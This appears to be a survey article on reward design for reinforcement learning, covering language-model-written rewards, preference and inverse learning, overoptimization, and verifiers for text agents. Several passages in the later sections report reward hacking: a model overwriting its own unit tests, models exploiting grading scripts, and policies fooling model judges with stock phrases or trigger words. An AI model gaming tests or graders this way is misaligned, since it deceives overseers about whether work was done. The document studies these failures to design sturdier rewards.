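| MLREF paper, 7 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |

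MLREF's policies scored 0.997 on the cabinet task, against 0.701 for RF-Agent and 0.397 for Eureka. But the normalization gives this task more weight than the other six combined, and without the cabinet task Eureka comes first. R2E still leads RF-Agent, but by 9% instead of 16%.

The choice of language model may matter more than these differences in method. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o, MLREF's average on three tasks fell to 41% of its full result. Removing the module library lowered it only to 73%. ARBO gained almost nothing with a language model that doesn't reason before answering.

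### Judging policies without a ready-made score

All these searches need a benchmark score to rank their candidates, but such a score may not exist for a new task and can miss part of what the designer wants. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to judge the candidates. The system, RDA, splits an instruction into subtasks and writes a reward term for each. After training, the vision-language model is given recordings of the policy, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and revises both the subtasks and the code.

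In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a package with its hands. Under an early policy, the robot moved the package to the goal by leaning its torso against it. A success score would have counted this as a success, but the judge gave the hand-contact subtask only 0.5. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact readings. If the left hand reads 0.8 and the right hand reads 0, the reward for moving the package is zero.

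Lee and colleagues tested RDA with GPT-5 on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. They ran 5 rounds, with 4 candidates per round for the tabletop tasks and 8 for the humanoid ones. A tabletop search used 1 billion simulation steps in total. GPT-4.1 rated how well the final policies followed the instructions.

| Tasks | Measure | RDA | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Followed instructions | 0.95 | 0.87 |
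| Tabletop | Succeeded | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Humanoid | Followed instructions | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Humanoid | Succeeded | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Human-written rewards did worse than both RDA and Eureka on every measure. On the humanoid tasks, RDA followed instructions better than Eureka but succeeded less often. The lower success rate may be acceptable if Eureka's successes include throwing a package that the robot was supposed to push. However, one vision-language model guided RDA and a similar one graded it, so the grader could have missed the same mistakes as the guide.

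LEARN-Opt, from Cardenoso and Caarls, has the language model write both the reward and the score used to compare candidate rewards. It starts from a written description of the system and the goal, without the source code. Three separate analyzers each define a measure of success, turn it into a program and rank the candidates by it, and a majority vote picks the winner. For a warehouse, one analyzer might count late orders while another measures the average delay.

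LEARN-Opt ran searches of five rounds, with eight candidate rewards per round, on the five tasks described earlier. The best of ten searches beat the default reward on three tasks, including the cabinet, but the average search, like Eureka's, did worse than the default on all five. Finding the best search therefore took 400 training runs. The comparison also used human-written measures to pick that search, although LEARN-Opt is meant to work without them.

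Some behavior is hard to describe in a reward. *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra on 19 robot tasks, including a handstand by a gorilla-shaped robot. In a user study, policies from a loop like Eureka's, which revised only the reward, got an average rating of 2.10. Policies that learned to imitate a generated reference motion got 3.60, and those from RoboForge, which could revise both the motion and the reward, got 3.97. RoboForge used at most three trainings per task, so the study didn't test a long search. Still, the results suggest that style remains hard to express through a reward alone, even with a much stronger language model.

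### What this says about large action sets

The evidence for large action sets is thin, because nearly all the tests above used robots with continuous motor commands.

The number of actions has little effect on writing the reward. A program that counts on-time orders is the same whether the scheduler has a hundred assignments to choose from or a million. Large action sets cause difficulty later, when the search trains and ranks policies. If the scheduler scores zero under every candidate reward, the search has no basis for choosing one. This already happens on hard robot tasks. In one R2E search, all the first-round rewards for a two-handed lifting task scored zero, and the Explorer found a working reward only after reading the failed ones. Larger action sets probably make such rounds more common.

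Li and colleagues tested ARBO on a simulated power grid with 273 actions, the largest discrete action set with a reported size. The actions included switching lines and changing how much power a generator supplies. The score ran from −100 to 100, with 0 for doing nothing. After 128 candidates, ARBO's score was 2.9 times the average of the other methods. Its agent completed the most four-week scenarios, while four of the five other methods completed none. The ratio is hard to interpret because the scale includes zero and negative numbers, but the completed scenarios are clear evidence of an advantage.

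Each grid policy trained for only 10,240 steps, or about 37 tries per action if the agent tried every action equally often. With a million actions, the same coverage would take about 37 million steps per candidate, and nearly 5 billion for a search over 128 candidates. A policy that shares what it learns between similar actions would need fewer steps.

In the same paper's traffic tests, a separate learner controlled each set of signals. The largest network had 16 intersections with eight settings each, or about 3 × 10^14 combinations, but each learner chose among only eight settings. All the search methods finished at about the same level, probably because vehicle delays gave useful feedback at every step. These tests differ in much more than the number of actions, so they can't show how that number affects reward design.

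Two systems apply similar loops to games. One, Auto MC-Reward (2024), was designed for Minecraft. According to Cardenoso and Caarls, one part writes the reward, a second checks the code, and a third suggests changes after studying the agent's attempts.

*PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to build game levels by changing one tile at a time. The researchers tested it on four short stories, such as one where the player must meet a bat, collect a key and leave through a door. Before training, a random agent plays briefly under each reward the language model writes, so that the model can correct rewards that are too large or hardly vary. After training, the language model examines the finished levels and revises the reward. A path-finding program checks whether the player's route matches the story. Baek and colleagues report a substantial improvement over an earlier version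 without this feedback, and performance comparable to humans'.

The size of the action set in level building depends on how the designer defines an edit. In a level of 16 × 16 tiles with seven tile types, the agent has seven actions if the environment chooses which tile to change next, and 1,792 if the agent chooses the tile as well. Both versions can produce the same 7^256 (about 10^216) levels and use the same reward program.

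## Learning a reward from comparisons and demonstrations

An experienced dispatcher may be unable to write a formula for a good shift, but can say which of two shifts went better or show how to run one. A program can fit a reward to these comparisons and demonstrations. But when there are a million possible actions, it is difficult for the designer to collect enough evidence about the right ones.

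### Bradley-Terry reward fitting

The usual method shows a judge two attempts, a and b, and asks which is better. A network r gives each attempt a score, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the scores into the probability that the judge prefers a:

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the model's probability that the judge picks a is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. If the judge picks a, the loss is 0.31 and the update pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.27. If the judge picks b, the loss is 1.31 and the update pushes in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.73, so choices with a lower predicted probability change the reward more.

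For attempts with several steps, the score is the sum of the rewards at each step, so judgments about whole clips can train a reward for single steps. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. If all the clips have the same length, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step changes none of the predictions. But if an episode ends when the robot delivers its parcel, the extra 0.1 rewards the robot for delaying, just as the carrying bonus did.

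### Vision-language models as judges

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun et al., 2024) replaces the human judge with a vision-language model that needs only a sentence describing the goal. While the policy trains with the current reward model, the program saves images of the results. At intervals, it draws random pairs of these images and prompts the vision-language model to compare each pair in words, then choose the first image, the second or neither. The program discards the pairs without a preference, retrains the reward model on the rest, and recalculates the rewards of all stored experience before policy training continues.

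On six of seven simulated control tasks, this worked at least as well as labels computed from the benchmark's reward. On all seven, it worked better than asking the judge for a score between 0 and 1. On the drawer-opening task, most of those scores were probably 0, and the network fitted to them learned to output 0 everywhere.

The judge often can't tell two images apart, though, and an untrained policy produces few images worth comparing. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. The vision-language model first writes a rough reward as code. The policy trains on this reward until its return stops improving, then switches to the learned reward. A second network predicts whether the judge will be able to tell two images apart, and the program chooses pairs by multiplying this probability by how much the answer should improve the reward model.

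SPEAR averaged 88.9% success on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, whose actions were three movements and a gripper command. RL-VLM-F reached 65.1% with the same judge, and a reward written as code reached 63.4%. SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach 30% success at opening a drawer, while RL-VLM-F needed 1,640. The two received nearly the same number of usable answers, 676 and 729, so most of the difference came from SPEAR making fewer unanswerable queries. In a test with a simulated judge, choosing the pairs where the reward model's predictions were least certain gave 21% success, compared with 14% for random pairs. Choosing answerable pairs gave 70%, and combining the two criteria gave 81%.

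A judge can also rank several images at once. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three to five images and fitted the reward with the Plackett-Luce model. This model treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining item. If three images have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them from highest to lowest is 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%. Across three robot tasks, rankings showed no clear advantage over pairwise comparisons.

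In those experiments, RL-VLM-F opened the drawer 92% of the time, compared with 34% in SPEAR's tests. The judge, the camera view and the length of training all differed, so success rates from different papers are weak evidence of which method is better. Good results on one task also don't guarantee good results on another. An oracle baseline closed a door every time, while no method that used the vision-language model succeeded more than 54% of the time.

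Other systems change what happens to the labels:

- *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) compares three frames from each clip and trains the policy on the preferences directly.
- *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) gets cheap labels from image-text similarity and sends a limited share of the doubtful ones to a more reliable judge.
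- *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses the learned score as a potential. If the environment has its own correct reward, errors in the learned score can then slow training but can't change which policy is best.

Learned and written rewards can fail on different tasks. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot on several gaits. They compared Eureka's written reward with a reward that LAPP learned only from a language model's preferences. On the trot, LAPP scored 0% and Eureka scored 79.6%. On the canter, LAPP scored 70.8% and Eureka scored 0.8%. LAPP normally adds its learned reward to a handwritten one, which the researchers removed for this comparison.

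### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. Ng and Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000 and pointed out that many rewards fit the same behavior. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Doubling a reward or adding a potential-based term also leaves the best policy unchanged. One remedy Ng and Russell proposed was to choose a reward that makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin.

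Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy version in 2008. The designer describes each path τ by features f(τ), such as the distance driven and the number of busy aisles crossed, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average features as the expert's paths. The method picks the most random of these, which adds no assumptions beyond the averages. When actions have predictable results, this distribution has the form

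$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{w\cdot f(\tau')}}$$

To find the weights w, the program raises the weight of any feature that appears more often in the expert's paths than in the model's, and lowers the weight of any that appears less often. Suppose two routes are identical except that one crosses a busy aisle, and a dispatcher avoids the aisle 73 times out of 100. With a weight of 0 on crossing the aisle, the model predicts 50. The weight falls to about −1, where the model predicts 73. With two options, the model's formula is the same as Bradley-Terry's.

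A reward of zero no longer fits the data because it predicts an even split, and doubling the weight doesn't fit because it predicts 88 out of 100. Some ambiguity remains, since a potential-based term can add the same amount to every complete path's total reward without changing the probabilities.

A demonstration can carry much more information than a comparison. A choice between two attempts gives at most one bit, while a choice among a million assignments can give up to 20 bits. But the sum in the formula has a million terms for each such decision, and the method assumes that the dispatcher weighed them all. If the dispatcher only ever considers 20 of the 1,000 robots, the method will treat the other 980,000 assignments as rejected, even though the dispatcher never considered them.

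Recent systems combine demonstrations with pretrained models. According to Sadikoglu and colleagues, ELEMENTAL generates reward features automatically and applies inverse reinforcement learning to visual demonstrations, while ReWiND learns a reward that takes a written instruction as input, so it can adapt to a new task without new demonstrations.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which applies similar reasoning to a reward that someone has already written. Designers usually write a reward with particular environments in mind. The written weights w̃ are therefore good evidence of the intended weights w* in those environments, but weaker evidence elsewhere. The method assumes that

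$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\tilde w}}\big[w^*\cdot f(\tau)\big]\Big)$$

Here π with subscript w̃ is the policy that the written reward produces in the familiar environment, and β measures how reliably the designer picks a reward that works there. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*.

Suppose a designer tuned the scheduler's reward in a warehouse without a cold room, and the company then installs the scheduler in a warehouse that has one. The written reward gives cold rooms a weight of 0. But intended weights of −10, 0 and +10 would all have led to the same behavior in the first warehouse, so we can't tell from the written reward which one the designer intended. If a shortcut through the cold room saves 30 meters, worth 0.3 points, a planner that assumes the worst of the three weights will take the longer route.

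Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in small grid worlds, where the agent avoided lava that the designer had not foreseen. The method needs a feature that marks the new thing as new. It can also be too cautious. In a warehouse where most of the million assignments involve something unfamiliar, a planner that always assumes the worst could end up doing very little.

### Learning an intrinsic reward from the score

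When a score exists but teaches slowly, a program can learn an extra reward that helps the policy improve it. Singh and colleagues searched thousands of candidate rewards for their simulated animal. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) replaced this kind of search with a gradient. They call the learned part an intrinsic reward, and its weights η change in an outer loop around ordinary training. The policy first takes a step from θ to θ′ using the environment's reward plus the intrinsic one. The outer loop then asks how a change in η would have altered the score of the new policy:

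$$\frac{\partial J(\theta')}{\partial\eta}=\frac{\partial J(\theta')}{\partial\theta'}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}$$

Suppose η is the size of a bonus for parking idle robots near a busy aisle. If raising η by 1 would have increased a policy weight by 0.2, and each unit of that weight adds 3 on-time orders, the gradient is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the bonus should grow. If parking there led to fewer on-time orders, the gradient would be negative and the bonus would shrink.

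This improved results on most of the Atari games (which have at most 18 actions) and simulated robot tasks that Zheng and colleagues tried. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues learned intrinsic rewards over an agent's whole lifetime and found that these could encourage useful exploration and transfer to other kinds of learners. Hu and colleagues (2020) used an outer loop that adjusts the weight of a handwritten shaping reward and can learn to ignore that reward if it is harmful. Google DeepMind (2025) extended the idea from the reward to the whole learning rule.

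The outer loop still needs some rollouts to get a nonzero real score. If every rollout scores 0, as with the scheduler rewarded only for a perfect shift, the outer loop's estimated gradient is also 0.

### What 10,000 comparisons can cover

Each comparison involves two actions, so 10,000 comparisons cover at most 20,000 of the warehouse's million assignments, or 2%. The reward model has to extrapolate to the other 98%, and these figures are for only one state. Even with a perfect judge, finding the best assignment by comparing pairs would take 999,999 comparisons, because every other assignment has to lose at least once.

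With good features, a learned reward can extrapolate beyond the labeled comparisons. If the reward depends only on distance, deadline and battery charge, a few thousand comparisons may be enough to fit it everywhere. But the effect of a property can't be learned from the labels if it never varied in the comparisons or if the features leave it out.

Optimization favors actions that the reward model scores too high. Suppose all actions are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring of 10 actions is overrated by 1.5 points on average, and the highest-scoring of a million by 4.9. The typical error is the same in both cases, so a test on randomly chosen actions wouldn't show the difference.

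An inaccurate reward model isn't always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking correct. If errors and true values are both normally distributed with the same spread, half of the highest-scoring option's apparent advantage is real, so choosing by score still helps.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the reward model overrates 10 of the million assignments by 10 points because they use a robot with a broken scanner. A random check of 1,000 assignments has about a 1% chance of including one of them, but a policy that maximizes the score will choose them.

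### Over-optimized reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and its "gold" score served as the true reward. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its comparisons. As the policy optimized a smaller model's score, the gold score first rose and then fell.

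The researchers described the curves with simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and for reinforcement learning, the gold scores were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

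where the constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. At d = 5, the gold score would be back where it started.

More data and larger reward models gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Penalizing the divergence acted like stopping training early, and didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence.

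*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Overoptimization also occurs with rewards based on written checklists. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a medical model's training score climbed to 72%, while its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined.

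Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from the coverage argument. They assume that the quality of one answer provides no information about another, so every answer outside the comparisons keeps an expected reward equal to the average. With M comparisons, the gain over the starting policy is then at most

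$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, the ceiling is about 4.45 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons and about 4.94 for 100,000. Ten times the data raises the ceiling by only 11%. The formula also suggests letting K grow with the logarithm of M, because optimizing further than the data supports risks exploiting errors.

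Real reward models generalize between answers, but the predicted shape still fitted well. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, and log M explained 99.0%. That difference is too small to identify the exact formula, but growth in proportion to M explained only 57%, which rules it out. The policies generated ordinary text, so the set of possible answers was extremely large.

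### Averaging reward models and placing labels better

A common defense is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to do this: use the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. All three fail when every model makes the same mistake, because the scores then agree.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging helps. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

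$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big)$$

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.55σ², about what two independent models would give. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share, so detecting one requires outside evidence or further assumptions. If all ten models learned from the same dispatchers' comparisons, and none of those involved a broken scanner, they could all give the same wrong score when a scanner breaks.

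Another approach is to find a reward model's errors before the policy learns to exploit them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to generate answers that fool a reward model, and adding these answers to the training data made the reward model harder to exploit. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on stored data, which is meant to keep the policy close to that data, can make reward hacking worse when the policy later learns from new attempts.

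Developers often label typical outputs of the current model, which seldom include the rare answers that optimization will favor. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, which draws answers from a policy already optimized against the flawed reward and keeps the less probable ones more often. Experts label these answers, and the developers use the labels to correct the reward before the final training run.

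Envelope sampling helps most when errors are rare and scattered. For example, a model might give bad answers 1% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 different answers that the reward overrates. If each label corrects only the answer it belongs to, the paper's formulas imply that about 20,000 labels from envelope sampling are enough to find all the bad answers with 95% probability. Even 180,000 labels on typical outputs would very probably miss some, and strong optimization would then concentrate on those. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the reward with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with typical outputs did not.

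For the warehouse, this would mean briefly training a scheduler on the current reward model and asking dispatchers about the assignments it tends to choose. RL-VLM-F similarly collects new comparisons as the policy changes, but it draws images at random from everything stored. Envelope sampling's guarantee also requires the true reward to be fairly close to the flawed one, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually can't verify this.

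## Rewarding agents that act through text

Language models are the most common case of reinforcement learning with an enormous action set. Training them with reinforcement learning is possible because pretraining on text has already made most outputs very improbable. With only two plausible tokens at each position, there would still be about 10^301 plausible answers of 1,000 tokens. But many would be the same solution in different words, so a few attempts have a fair chance of including a good one.

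In ALFWorld, an agent does chores in a simulated house by typing commands such as "go to cabinet 1". Feng, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *RewardFlow* that, before any reinforcement learning, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 3.9% of the chores and one with 7 billion completed 16.4%. If all chores were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success 27% of the time for the smaller model and 76% for the larger.

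A pretrained model can also be too weak for reinforcement learning to work. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to Llama-3.1-8B, but training became unstable and performance collapsed. The same method worked on a version of the model that had extra training on reasoning data.

The pretrained model sometimes matters more than the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Qwen may have seen the test during pretraining, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Better scores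 on an old benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a reward was good.

### From answer keys to model judges

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks checks that a program can run above learned verifiers, because a policy can game a model that grades it. By this reasoning, exact answer checks are the best grounded, followed by unit tests, simulated environments, written rubrics and model judges.

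All of them make mistakes. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻, so the difference that training can learn from is

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Gupta and Joshi report that, on one mathematics test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

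If the errors are random, a lower J mostly slows learning. Flipping the rewards of 40% of questions reduces J to 0.2, but one Qwen model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much worse. In a controlled arithmetic task, training with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" produced a model with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

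An exact answer check compares the final answer with a key. It takes very little computation, but someone has to supply the key, and the question must have a short, definite answer. Most of its errors waste training signal without harming the goal. Rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, often because of formatting, and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. A larger weakness is that the check ignores how the model reached its answer. One logic benchmark was meant to elicit general rules but checked only the predicted labels, and one model listed the labels without finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

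In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness exactly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features with 124,416 possible combinations, few enough to compute which features had decided each case. When the reward checked only the words "allow" and "block", nearly every attempt was right, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave no signal, and the explanations did not improve.

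Unit tests take more work, because someone must write them and the training system must run the model's code in isolation. They also tend to accept incorrect code. According to Gupta and Joshi, a determined attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. When a small model called Phi-4-mini could overwrite its own tests, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Having a language model write more tests does not reliably fix this, because 61.9% of such tests in one audit were defective and rejected correct code.

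In a simulated environment, the reward usually depends on the final state, such as whether the agent bought the right product. Running the simulated shops, terminals or phones takes the most resources. Thirteen leading models exploited the scripts that grade such tasks at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Making the scripts harder to exploit cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing how often models completed tasks legitimately.

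A language model can also replace the environment. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to predict what a terminal, website or phone would return after an action, then used them to train agents in about 4,000 simulated environments. No real machine has to run, but the feedback is less closely tied to how a real one behaves. The team scored the predictions on five qualities, and factual accuracy scored lowest. An agent could earn reward for a command that would fail on a real computer.

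A written rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and a language model usually does the grading. Writing the rubric takes expert time, and grading takes at least one model call per answer. Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors by the grader from errors in the rubric. In one medical study, the share of newly credited criteria that a weak grader had credited by mistake rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong grader did not show this trend, but judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

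A criterion can fail even when a program checks it perfectly. In another experiment, Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded explanations for citing enough features to determine the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones. The model learned to add irrelevant features, in one case citing eight when only three mattered. The written reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward, which also penalized irrelevant features, raised the true score to 0.871.

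A model judge that scores answers directly needs no rubric, but it is often the easiest to fool. Single symbols or stock openings made Llama-3-70B approve wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. When developers trained a policy against a vulnerable judge, 94.3% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Fine-tuning a judge on known tricks helps, but a new search can find others. A judge is also expensive to run, since it has to read every attempt.

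### RLAR: a different reward for each query

No single reward suits a model that has to do mathematics, write code, translate and chat. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to build a library of rewards and choose one for each query. The library starts with one general reward model. A router reads the query, the answer and a reference answer, then either picks an existing reward or asks for a new one.

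New rewards come from two tools. WrapLLM searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a suitable reward model of up to 10 billion parameters, downloads it and writes the code to run it. CodeVerify chooses the best of up to five ways to check an answer by program, such as extracting a number or running code on test cases, and implements it. The system tests each new reward before adding it to the library.

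With GPT-5 running the agents, the researchers trained two models with GRPO. The table gives average scores over mathematics, code, translation and chat.

| Reward used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Best single reward model | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| Rewards chosen by people for each task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 judging every answer | 39.9 | 45.9 |
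| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 61.9% is the trained Qwen model's improvement over the untrained one. RLAR's lead over GPT-5 as a judge is less than 2 points on either model, but it used 23.7 million API tokens instead of about 120 million and 72 GPU hours instead of 288.

Part of Qwen's gain probably comes from formatting. The grade-school mathematics set required a special mark before the answer, and the untrained model scored 32%. Training with three ordinary reward models reduced the score to 0, because they let the policy use another dataset's format everywhere. RLAR's written check enforced the required format, and the score rose to 93.7%.

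In a separate test on 400 examples, the router chose among 50 existing reward models. Its choices ranked the preferred answer first by a clear margin 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 51.5% when all 50 were averaged. However, the router relies on each model's documentation, and the system tests a downloaded model only by comparing its description with that documentation. Feng, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an overstated description could mislead the router.

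### RLAC: checking the likeliest mistake

Some answers have too many criteria to check. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and a program can receive endlessly many inputs. *RLAC*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), rests on the observation that an answer is fully correct only if its worst criterion passes:

$$\prod_{c} R(s,a,c)=\min_{c} R(s,a,c)$$

Here R is 1 if answer a to prompt s meets criterion c, and 0 otherwise. If the answer fails any criterion, both sides are 0, so finding one failed criterion is enough.

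A second language model, the critic, reads the generator's answer and proposes a criterion that the answer probably fails, such as getting a doubtful date right or handling a tricky input. An outside validator checks only that criterion. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the answer fails, the generator receives 1 if it passes, and the other model receives 0. Both models keep training, so the critic has to find new weaknesses as the generator fixes old ones.

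The critic becomes more useful as errors get rarer, because random checks find fewer of them. Before training, Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies contained about 34 claims, 12 of them wrong, so checking one at random would find an error 35% of the time. After training, 3 of 27 claims were wrong, which lowered that rate to 11%.

On these biographies, RLAC raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9%. A fixed reward model reached 72.3%, and a method that checked every claim reached 86.7%. Checking every claim needed 439,000 validator calls, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. These counts leave out the compute used to run and train the critic.

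With the smaller Qwen3-4B, freezing the critic gave a slightly higher share of correct claims than training it, 82.5% against 81.7%. But this was because the generator wrote less, with 17.8 correct claims per biography instead of 21.6. When the validator returned random verdicts, training made the generator worse, so RLAC still depends on a reliable validator.

The gains on programming were smaller. RLAC raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average over nine test scores from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on the full set of unit tests raised it to 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. Much of that reduction came from using 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000, but RLAC also ran only about a quarter as many tests per problem.

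### URPO: one model as player and referee

A separate reward model takes up memory and stays fixed while the policy improves. URPO uses the same model to write answers and to judge them. Each training batch contains mathematics and coding problems that a program can check, sets of answers that people or other models have ranked, and open-ended instructions.

For the ranked sets, the model scores N answers and earns a reward for putting them in the right order. This reward is Kendall's τ:

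$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Suppose the correct order is A, B, C and the model scores them 8, 5 and 6. It orders two of the three pairs correctly and reverses B and C, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. For an open-ended instruction, the model writes eight answers, reads them together and scores them. GRPO then uses those scores as rewards. The first 100 training steps leave out open-ended instructions, so that the model learns to judge answers before its own scores are used as rewards.

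Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with URPO and, for comparison, with GRPO guided by a separate reward model. The URPO model scored higher on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions (44.8 versus 42.2), and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions (16.5% versus 12.1%). The AIME gap is fewer than 3 of the 60 problems. With Qwen3-8B, the URPO model was better at following instructions but no better at mathematics.

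The paper also reports that URPO became a better judge than the separate reward model, scoring 85.2 against 83.6 on RewardBench. The 85.2 comes from a version trained without open-ended instructions, which scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval, so it is not the same model that scored 44.8 there. Without the ranked answers, the judging score fell to 62.4, not far above the untrained model's 57.2. A model that starts with so little skill as a judge seems to need outside comparisons before it can usefully grade itself.

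### RewardFlow: credit for single steps

An agent that shops online may take twenty steps and earn a reward only at the end. If it finds the right product and then orders the wrong size, plain GRPO discourages all twenty steps. RewardFlow finds the useful steps by comparing attempts that passed through the same situation.

The method first merges matching states from all attempts at a task into a graph, with an arrow for each step an agent took. It then works backward from the successful endings to assign each state a potential Φ, which is γ^d for a state d steps from the nearest success and 0 for a state with no known route to success. The reward for a step is the change in potential, as in potential-based shaping but without discounting the new state's potential.

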